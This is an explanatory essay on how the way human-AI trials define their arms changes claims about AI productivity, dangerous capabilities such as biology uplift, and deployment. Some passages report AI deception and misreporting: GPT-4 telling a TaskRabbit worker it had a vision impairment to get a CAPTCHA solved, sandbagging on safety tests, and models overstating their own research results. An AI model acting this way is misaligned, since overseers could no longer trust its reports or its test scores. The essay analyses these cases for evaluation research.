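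The scoring may also have helped the AI, because an empty box earned no points. Doctors spent about nine minutes reading, thinking and typing on a typical case, while GPT-4 can fill in every box in seconds. Clinicians had also already selected and summarised the information in each case, so the 92% doesn't measure how well GPT-4 would do with a patient who has to be interviewed and examined.

People with AI often do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reported this pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, and their 2026 analysis extends it to generative AI. But a meta-analysis can't separate the effects of people's judgement and their prompts if the original experiments didn't. A small gain in one trial also doesn't mean that doctors gain little from GPT-4 in all their work. In a similar trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*,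 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

### Training as a co-intervention

A course on prompting an AI can also teach people to do the task better themselves. Suppose a firm gives its lawyers a one-day course before they start using a chatbot, and the instructor demonstrates the chatbot on sample contracts. The lawyers see it find a badly drafted liability cap, and from then on they look for that problem themselves. They would now review contracts better even without the chatbot.

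If only the AI arm takes the course, the measured effect of the AI includes the effect of this legal knowledge. Giving the course to both arms prevents this, but the lawyers in the comparison arm have then taken a course that most lawyers haven't. In an invented example of how much this can matter, lawyers score 50 with neither the course nor the chatbot, 54 with the chatbot alone, 56 with the course alone and 70 with both.

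| AI arm | Comparator | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Neither | 4 | Access for untrained lawyers |
| Course and chatbot | Neither | 20 | The course and access together |
| Course and chatbot | Course | 14 | Access for trained lawyers |
| Course and chatbot | Chatbot | 16 | The course for lawyers who have access |

A vendor could advertise a gain of 20 points from its chatbot, although the course alone would produce 6 of those points. A firm whose lawyers have no time for a course should expect a gain of 4 points.

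In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) trained all 60 doctors in their trial in Pakistan before randomly giving half of them access to GPT-4o. LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, says the training took 20 hours and covered how to recognise the AI's mistakes. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), it also covered prompting. The doctors then had 75 minutes for up to six cases, which were scored in much the same way as in Goh and colleagues' trial.

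Doctors with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and doctors with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. However, LUMS reports that doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, often because the AI had missed a warning sign or something about the patient's circumstances.

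We can't tell how much of the difference between the 27.5 points and the 2 points in the American trial is due to the training, because the trials also used different models, doctors and time limits. The Pakistani doctors without AI scored 42.6% and the American ones 74%, so the AI had far more room to improve scores in Pakistan. LUMS says the study suggests that access alone isn't enough and that training is essential. That may well be true, but the trial can't show it, because every doctor had the training. Qazi and colleagues measured the third row of the table above, but their conclusion about training concerns the fourth.

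A factorial trial could answer both questions by assigning training and access separately, but it would need four groups of doctors, which is expensive when the training takes 20 hours. A cheaper way to limit the leak is to take the course examples from another field, such as tenancy agreements for lawyers who will be tested on supply contracts. Researchers could also give the comparator arm an equally long course on a legal database, so that both arms get the same amount of attention, but they would then be comparing two kinds of training as well as two sets of tools.

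In METR's trial, the same developers worked with and without AI, so they could use whatever they learned from the training in both conditions. But this design can't remove the effects of habit. Becker and colleagues note that developers' skills without AI may fade as they spend more time with it, which would make the AI look more useful by weakening the comparator.

### Forecasters with a weaker assistant

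A comparator can also contain an AI system. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked people on Prolific to forecast six quantities, including a stock index and the number of commercial flights on a given day. The chat window looked the same in all three arms. In one treatment arm, the assistant was GPT-4-Turbo with a long prompt based on the habits of unusually accurate forecasters. In the other, the researchers told the same model to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. The control group's assistant was DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts.

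Forecasting errors were 24% smaller than the control group's with the well-prompted assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one. This is odd, because when the researchers asked the assistants directly for forecasts, the biased one was further off on all six questions. Much of the biased assistant's apparent advantage came from a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, a vastly smaller number, and the biased assistant's users did better because they guessed much higher. Without that question, errors fell by 41% with the well-prompted assistant and 29% with the biased one. But the researchers excluded it after seeing the data, so this comparison of the two prompts is weaker evidence than the planned one.

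The control group's assistant, DaVinci-003, was a weaker model and also refused to forecast, so the trial can't show which difference mattered. More importantly, the trial had no group that forecast without an assistant. If talking to DaVinci-003 distracted people, both GPT-4-Turbo arms could have beaten the control group without beating people who had no AI. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and think it unlikely. But most readers will take the paper's subtitle, "LLM Assistants Improve Human Forecasting Accuracy", to mean a comparison with people working alone.

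Giving the control group a weak assistant rather than none is sensible, because people who have to open a website and discuss a question may think harder about it than people who can rush through a form, whatever the assistant tells them. Giving everyone a chat window removes that difference, as a placebo does in a drug trial. The design measures how much more a strong forecasting assistant helps than a weak one. A company deciding whether its analysts should have an assistant at all would need a comparison with people who have none.

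Schoenegger and colleagues excluded participants who sent their assistant no messages or failed an attention check, which left 991 of the original 1,152. The result is therefore closer to the effect of using the assistant than to the effect of having access to it. Such exclusions can also introduce bias. If impatient people gave up on the weak assistant but persisted with the strong one, the remaining groups would no longer be alike.

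### Keeping the arms apart

A dummy assistant also helps control for participants' expectations. In a drug trial, neither group knows who has the real pill, but people will almost certainly notice that they are chatting with an AI. They may work harder because they expect it to help, or check its answers less because they trust it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees avoid telling graders which arm a participant was in where they can, but this doesn't change the participants' own expectations. A firm whose lawyers will know they have AI can count the effect of that knowledge as part of the result, but someone who wants to know how much the AI's advice itself helps needs to exclude it.

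The practitioners also worry about *contamination*, which occurs when people in the comparator arm use the AI they were meant to avoid. One of them contrasted this with drug trials, where a control patient usually cannot get the drug. Anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot in seconds. If AI raises everyone's score by 10 points and a fifth of the comparator arm uses it, the measured difference shrinks to 8 points. Information can also spread without anyone breaking a rule, for example when a lawyer with AI tells a colleague in the other arm which clause the chatbot flagged. Researchers call this a *spillover*, and it is most likely in classrooms and offices where participants know one another.

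Some researchers lend participants restricted laptops or block AI websites on the network. Others schedule the arms at different times so that participants don't meet. Researchers may also monitor AI use and exclude violators, or let people admit after the study, without penalty, that they used AI. Excluding violators can bias the comparison, however. If the people who found the task hardest were the ones who turned to AI, removing them leaves a stronger control group and makes the AI look less useful. A bonus for good work makes participants try as hard as they would in a real job, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

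Participants' skill with AI varies, which can add noise to the result or leave small arms unbalanced. The practitioners suggest measuring this skill at recruitment, randomising participants within each skill level, and adjusting for any remaining differences in the analysis.

The AI can change too. While planning a cybersecurity experiment, one practitioner noticed that a model that used to run code and install tools was refusing more often, although its name was the same. The earlier version was no longer available.

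Suppose a supplier updates its model halfway through an eight-week trial comparing lawyers who have AI with lawyers who don't. The old model raises a review's score by 10 points and the new one raises it by 20. If everyone gets the update at once and the lawyers work at a steady pace, the trial will show a gain of 15 points. The comparison is still valid because the lawyers were assigned at random. But the estimand has changed from the effect of one model to the effect of having this product during those eight weeks. The 15-point gain is an average over two models, and no future customer will be able to buy that mix.

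An update that reaches only some participants can do more damage. Suppose both arms have AI and the researchers want to know what a prompting course adds. The trained lawyers opened their accounts at the course, a week before the others, and the supplier updates the oldest accounts first. If the course raises scores by 5 points and the new model raises them by 10, the trained lawyers will lead by 15 until the others get the update. Randomisation can't prevent this, because the update comes afterwards and reaches one arm first. If the supplier chose accounts at random instead, each arm would have about the same mixture of models, and the comparison would be noisier but unbiased.

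Practitioners would like suppliers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, label every change and give researchers secure access to old versions, but suppliers may have little reason to cooperate. Without their help, researchers can still record the date of every session and run the arms at the same time throughout the trial, so that an update can't affect only one of them.

Even if the AI system never changed, the tools available to the control group would. Studies differ in what they let the control group use, from basic internet search to advice from human experts, and ordinary software keeps acquiring AI features. One practitioner compared this to a frog in slowly heating water. If each new model is tested against people who already have last year's tools, every study may report a small gain while the total change becomes very large. Repeating an old study with a new model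 would help, but it requires new participants each time. The practitioners suggest that researchers describe exactly which tools the AI displaces and agree on standard sets of control tools for common settings such as academic research.

### Developers who avoid working without AI

METR faced a harder version of this problem when it repeated its developer trial. METR (2026) reports that the new experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

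METR considers these figures, which appear to reverse the 19% slowdown, an unreliable guide to the size of the change. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

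Suppose AI cuts one task from 20 hours to 2 and saves 10% on each of ten two-hour tasks, reducing the total from 40 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the 20-hour task from the trial, the measured saving will be only 10% instead of 50%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to tasks that enter the trial.

After assignment, some developers were also less likely to finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the comparator would look faster than it was. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, at least for these developers. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI, so not all of the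 avoidance reflects a belief in AI's usefulness.

METR is considering several changes. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but they would no longer be doing their own real work, which was the main strength of the original trial. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would make it harder to hold back particular tasks. But it would deter even more of the keenest AI users and require more developers to detect the same effect.

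One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested studying staged releases, so that nobody has to be asked to give up AI. Companies often release a new tool in stages because they can't supply everyone at once. If the order doesn't depend on who is most skilled or most eager, researchers can compare the people who get the tool early with those still waiting for it. The people waiting would keep whatever AI they already had, so researchers would measure what the new tool adds to the old ones. That may be the more useful figure for an employer whose programmers already refuse to work without AI.

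## How arm definitions change claims about dangerous capabilities

An AI company that underestimates how much its model helps attackers may release it without the safeguards it needs, which is a more serious mistake than an employer losing some savings by underestimating how much AI helps its programmers. The largest developers therefore test new models for dangerous abilities, mainly in biology, hacking and AI research, and publish policies that tie each level of ability to particular safeguards. The human work in these tests can mislead readers in two opposite ways.

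### What a failure proves and what a success proves

A model that fails a hacking test has failed only with the prompts, tools and number of attempts that the testers gave it. Somebody who misuses the model later may have better prompts and tools, or make more attempts. The testers can say the model is unable to do the task only if they tried at least as hard to get a success as that person will. A single success proves that the model can do the task with the help it had. To say that it did the task by itself, the testers need a complete account of that help, because anything they leave out might have been necessary for the success.

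A model looks safer than it is when testers elicit its abilities poorly, and more independent than it is when they don't disclose the help it received. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games ranged from 13.3% to 97.9%, depending on the setup. If those games had tested a dangerous skill, testers who used only the plainest setup would have reported that the model mostly lacked it.

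The number of attempts also matters. If a model fails 100 independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect about 30 successes. The attacker would still have to recognise a success. This is easy in hacking, where a program either breaks in or doesn't, but much harder in biology, where each check takes laboratory work.

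OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the company's release decisions, asks testers to approximate everything the attacker they have in mind could get from the model. They use the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. Without such a version, testers would record refusals as failures, although an attacker may know how to get around them. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, testers should also consider training the model further, since outsiders could do the same. OpenAI treats the resulting score as a lower bound because engineers keep finding better scaffolds.

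A model could also do worse on a safety test than it would in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Better prompts may not fix this. Under the framework, evaluators either find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautiously high score.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

The best-known claim of AI autonomy comes from OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether they were talking to a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

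GPT-4 could not use the website itself. Researchers prompted it and carried out its actions, so the arm consisted of GPT-4 and a person at a keyboard. Many people nonetheless retold the episode as a story about an AI that had hired and deceived a human on its own. GPT-4 did write the lie, so the episode is good evidence that it could invent a plausible excuse when one was useful, but weak evidence that it could have found and hired a worker without help.

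The same round of testing also led to the claim that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources, although the testers had not trained it further for those tasks. The positive claim needed a fuller account of human help, but no one could rely on the negative claim for long without stronger elicitation.

A more recent claim has the same two parts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that Astra was the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, and that it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". The Preparedness Framework's wording is that a model does this "without human intervention". A model that needs a person to choose the target and correct its course twice a day would fit the announcement but not the framework. OpenAI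 may have meant the same thing by both phrases, but only a record of what people did during the tests would settle it. The difference hardly matters for deciding on safeguards, since an attacker could also correct the model twice a day, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the model could carry out such an attack by itself.

### Which comparator, and whose skill

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry compares people who have the model with people who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A model crosses the threshold if it gives novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known threat. The "Critical" level includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new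 threat, so the assumed user changes along with the level of danger.

Fixing the comparator at 2021 keeps it from improving along with the models. However, researchers cannot fully recreate 2021 conditions for a control group. They can block chatbots, but search engines, videos and websites have changed since then, and so have the people who use them.

The threshold also leaves open how many novices the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that the threshold could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. If a model enabled one novice in 10,000, a hundred novices in a trial's AI arm would almost certainly all fail. So if helping 0.01% is enough to meet the threshold, no trial of a practical size could show that a model was below it.

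OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with a California law and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, each company defines its own risk tiers. OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical threats repeats the comparison with 2021, but its first tier covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines and doesn't name a year. The two documents also define severe harm differently. The governance framework includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe harm only under the governance framework.

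Google DeepMind works from expected harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been in its current version, 3.1, since April. To apply the previous version to one of its models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* looked for scenarios in which the model could give attackers "meaningful uplift" that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale. In its simplest form, that quantity is

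added harm = number of people who try × increase in their chance of success × harm from each success

A trial with novices can estimate only the middle term. Google DeepMind based its estimates on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and it calls them highly uncertain. A model that raises the chance of success by one percentage point could be a serious or a minor concern, depending on how many people the company expects to try.

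Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, relies on risk reports and outside review of them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the version that introduced this system, explains that once a model reaches Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds, Anthropic will keep at least ASL-3 protections, which include conversation filters, access controls and security measures, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI, by contrast, may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly and that its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. In effect, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021 to decide whether it is dangerous, but can also consider competitors' current models when deciding how to respond.

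In an invented example, a new model raises the share of novices who complete a stand-in laboratory task to 12%:

| Comparator | Succeed without the new model | Succeed with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 2% | 12% | 10 points, or six times as many |
| Today's internet and last year's AI models | 10% | 12% | 2 points, or 1.2 times as many |

The same 12% could cross a threshold based on the first comparator but fall well short of one based on the second. Elicitation changes the figure in the third column. If an engineer gave the novices a ready-made scaffold and 25% succeeded, the gain would be large against either comparator.

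Companies' actual thresholds for AI research show the same effect. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI doubling the rate of progress, a definition the company clarified in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear. OpenAI's Critical level includes a sustained fivefold speedup, in which a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it would have in 2024. If AI tripled the speed of research at both companies, measured from the same starting rate, this would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed criterion.

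### Three trials with novices

Trials in which novices attempt stand-in tasks are the most direct evidence on the biology thresholds. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest one in a physical laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested novices on computer-based tasks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small pilot (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

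| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57 (10 without a science background, 47 with one) | 10 employees of the laboratory |
| AI arm | Any model from three leading developers, plus the internet | Several leading models, with encouragement to use them | ChatGPT o1, plus the internet |
| Comparator | The internet, with AI blocked | The internet, without AI | The internet, without AI |
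| Preparation and help | Four hours of AI training for both arms | Some participants had prior experience of testing or prompting models | Experts helped people who were stuck, in both arms |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | About three days, with a second attempt allowed |
| Main result, with AI and without | 5.2% and 6.6% completed the core tasks | Over 17% and about 5% accuracy | 3 of 5 and 1 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt |

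In Hong and colleagues' trial, four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core sequence of tasks. The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people in either arm succeeded, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

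Other measures from the same trial favour AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. They also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It still seems the better guide to what AI contributed, because an attacker who has got further after eight weeks may keep going.

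Everyone in the trial took the four-hour LLM training course before random assignment, so the trial measured what access to models adds for people with a little training. One sentence in the paper defines the AI arm as having access to models "with LLM training" and the other arm as having the internet alone, which could suggest that only the AI arm took the course.

The models in the AI arm ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous conversations, so participants faced one fewer obstacle than ordinary users would. The models also changed during the study. Participants got GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 eleven days later. But participants wrote their own prompts, and some used almost no AI. Forty percent never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Participants in both arms named YouTube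 as their most helpful resource. The researchers warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case or of what would happen with better scaffolds.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16×" more accurate than novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often.

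The distinction affects how the two large trials compare. Their intervals overlap slightly on the scale that Hong and colleagues used, given a starting accuracy of 5%. Zhang and colleagues' interval then runs from about 2.4 to 5.3, while Hong and colleagues' interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62. Without the conversion, Zhang and colleagues' interval begins at 2.63, so a reader might conclude that the trials contradict each other.

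Zhang and colleagues also had models take most of the tests alone, and the models often beat novices who had AI help. On one molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, novices with AI scored 25% and experts without AI scored 33%. The models answered from a single prompt with no examples, so stronger elicitation might have widened their lead. On the longest virology task, the researchers gave a model zero whenever it refused to answer. This is a reasonable measure of what an ordinary customer would get, but it understates what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal.

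The same virology task was the only one of the eight sets on which AI didn't help novices, who averaged 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given every participant the published paper that the task was based on, so nobody had to search the literature for it. The novices without AI therefore had much more than internet access, which made them a stronger comparator than their label suggests. The models that worked alone didn't get the paper.

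Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except an AI model or a colleague.

At Los Alamos, three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, against one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that after the second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without it. But they also state that only one more person without AI succeeded, which would make that group's total two.

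The pilot was small, and it also added a human expert to both arms. When participants got stuck, the expert offered help, for example by suggesting another prompt without giving away the next step. This let the researchers see how people handled every stage, but Romero-Severson and colleagues say it also means that the comparator's results should not be taken as "ground truth". The help may have narrowed the gap between the arms if people without AI got stuck more often, or widened it if better prompts made the AI more useful. The researchers had also done some elicitation before the comparison. In early runs, they tried a version of ChatGPT with audio and video, but it kept giving instructions to press red buttons on machines that had none, so they switched to o1.

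Anthropic has run trials in which novices with access to one of its models planned how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as having as few as 8 to 10 participants, too few to estimate a moderate effect precisely. Paskov and colleagues write that published accounts of uplift studies often leave out important details of the method for security reasons. Outsiders may then be unable to tell whether a high figure came from the model, the participants' instructions or a weak comparator.

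### Why the findings differ

Both large trials gave people access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models doesn't explain much of the contrast between them. The most obvious difference is that one took place at a laboratory bench and the other at a computer. A model can write the answer to a written question, and the participant only has to submit it. In a laboratory, the participant also has to keep the samples clean and notice when something looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the model tended to do better, but deferring would help much less in a task that requires steady hands.

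The arms also differed in how participants were encouraged and prepared to use AI. Zhang and colleagues encouraged people in the AI arm to use it, some of whom had experience prompting or testing models. Hong and colleagues gave participants a short general course and then let them decide whether to use AI, so their result is closer to the effect of having access to AI than the effect of using it skillfully.

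"Novice" meant something different in each study. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants studied a biological subject, though none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. The ten people who did the written tests for Zhang and colleagues came from fields such as English and philosophy. OpenAI defines a novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background, which fits the biology students better than the people from English and philosophy. A trial of people with no such background will overstate the uplift that matters for OpenAI's threshold if they gain the most because they start from the least, but understate it if they gain less because they can't tell good advice from bad.

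Ratios can also mislead when baselines differ. On growing cells, the easiest of Hong and colleagues' core tasks, 55.3% succeeded without AI and 68.8% with it. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.8. Zhang and colleagues' starting accuracy was 5%, so it could have risen twentyfold. The gains are almost the same in percentage points, at about 13 on growing cells and 12 on the computer-based tasks.

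None of this shows what would happen in a trial at a laboratory bench with the strongest elicitation. Researchers could find out by adding a third arm to a trial like Hong and colleagues', in which novices use a product that an engineer has built for the purpose. The product would ask for photographs and check each plan before the user starts. Comparing this arm with the ordinary AI arm would show how much worse the novices did when they wrote their own prompts.

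### Research on AI by AI

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested how far models can get in AI research without human researchers. Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method that was as good as a recent one invented by humans. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although each had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to work with. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

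People supplied the goal, the budget and the standard of success. They also chose a problem that human researchers had recently solved, which guaranteed that a better method existed. Someone doing original research can't know that in advance. The models still fell far short with this help, so the result is stronger evidence against their ability to do research independently than failure on an open problem would be. Two newer models did better, but they had already learned about the human method in training, so their scores reflect other people's published work as well as research ability.

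Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. People supplied the questions, which may be the hardest part of research, and judged the results.

The same result can be evidence for reaching one threshold and against reaching another. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Agents that do all the engineering on a project are some evidence that this level has been reached. The Critical level includes an agent that surpasses human research scientists, and agents whose results the original authors rejected are evidence that it hasn't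 been reached. Two projects are too few to establish whether agents have reached either level.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below the High level for self-improvement. Epoch AI's 15% figure is consistent with that judgement but doesn't test it, because the threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers, and Epoch AI's models worked without researchers. A model could double the output of a researcher who invents training methods, even if it couldn't invent one itself.

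### The objection that nobody uses AI this way

Critics of maximal elicitation can point to the trials, in which novices forgot to upload pictures, wrote poor prompts and sometimes did worse than the model they were using. Almost no user works with the best scaffold, the strongest settings and no refusals, so a company that bases its safeguards on a test under those conditions may block many legitimate biologists to stop a few hypothetical attackers. Hong and colleagues say benchmarks may overestimate how useful models are to untrained novices.

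The critics are largely right about estimates of present harm. Trials with ordinary users are the best evidence of how many more people could complete a laboratory procedure this year because of chatbots, and Hong and colleagues' modest figures are a better guide than any score from a model working alone.

A decision to release a model covers a longer period, during which people may become much better at using AI. If a company releases the weights, it can't take them back when people improve. Nor does each person need to learn the skill, because one competent engineer can build a scaffold and put it online for thousands of people who could never have built it.

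Averages also matter less for misuse than for office work. A law firm gains little from a chatbot that helps one lawyer in a hundred, but a biological attack needs only one person or group to succeed, so the most capable users matter more than typical ones. Trials with about a hundred participants include very few highly capable users.

A stronger version of the objection is that OpenAI's threshold assumes a novice, but its elicitation rule assumes the best scaffolds available, which a novice wouldn't know how to build. Both assumptions can hold only if somebody else supplies the scaffold. That is plausible for a program that anyone can download, but much less so for an engineer who sits beside the novice and corrects each prompt. The framework partly allows for this, because testers are supposed to match the attacker in their threat model instead of using every resource they have. But the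 attacker's description then becomes part of the arm, so readers need to see it. Two companies could test the same model and in good faith reach different conclusions about whether it is safe to release, if one assumes a lone attacker with a chat window and the other assumes a lone attacker with a downloaded scaffold.

The two kinds of claim also have different consequences when the testers are wrong. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it couldn't rule this out. This is a sensible way to handle a negative claim, since testing can't show that nobody will ever find a better prompt. But it means OpenAI may treat a model as High only as a precaution, and anyone who cites that decision as a finding that the model enables novices to create weapons is misreporting it.

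## How arm definitions change claims about deployment

A hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI system needs to know how the system will perform with the hospital's own staff and patients, whereas safety testers have good reason to imagine the most capable user a model might have. To support a claim that the system is ready, which is a pragmatic aim, researchers need an arm with the prompts, users, support and supervision that will exist in routine use. Studies often fall short because researchers gave the system help that nobody will provide afterwards.

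### When the public writes the prompt

Who writes the prompt can matter a lot when a chatbot advises people about their health. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

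Participants played the patient. The researchers randomly assigned 340 of them to use GPT-4o, 343 to use Llama 3 and 314 to use Command R+. They told the other 301 to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants did up to two scenarios each, until every arm had 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly. On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

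| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The middle row shows how good the models' answers are when users write the prompts, which Goh and colleagues' trial with doctors did not measure. The average is 69%. The models alone score 60 points higher than the people using them, and about 26 of those points are lost before the chatbot mentions a relevant condition, with at least 34 lost afterwards.

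Some of the first loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the chatbot to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss is harder to interpret. The chatbots named about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct, so participants had to pick out the good suggestions and mostly failed. However, an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition. A participant who copied down everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%, so part of the loss may have come from participants listing too few conditions.

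Tests without human participants did not predict these results well. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the chatbot. When the researchers had a language model play the patients instead, scores were higher and only weakly related to those of the human participants.

All three models date from 2024, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants also read symptoms that doctors had written out. Real patients have to notice their own, though they know their history and care more about the answer. So the trial doesn't establish how patients would do with a chatbot today, but it does show that a score like 94.9% doesn't predict their results.

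### Testing the software and testing its readers

Researchers in medical imaging use two separate tests. In a standalone test, they run the software on scans with known diagnoses and score its output. In an assisted-reader test, radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, often several weeks apart so that they don't remember the scans. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists did no better with AI than without it, and did worse in both conditions than the AI alone.

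Nobody can work out the software's standalone score from the score of a radiologist using it, or the reverse, because the assisted score also depends on the radiologist's behaviour, which a standalone test doesn't measure. In an invented example, 100 scans contain a tumour. A radiologist finds 80 of them and the software finds 90, including 18 of the 20 that the radiologist missed. If the radiologist accepts a third of those 18 marks, they find 86 tumours, more than they found alone but fewer than the software found. If they accept all 18, they find 98, or fewer if they also stop looking carefully at scans the software left unmarked.

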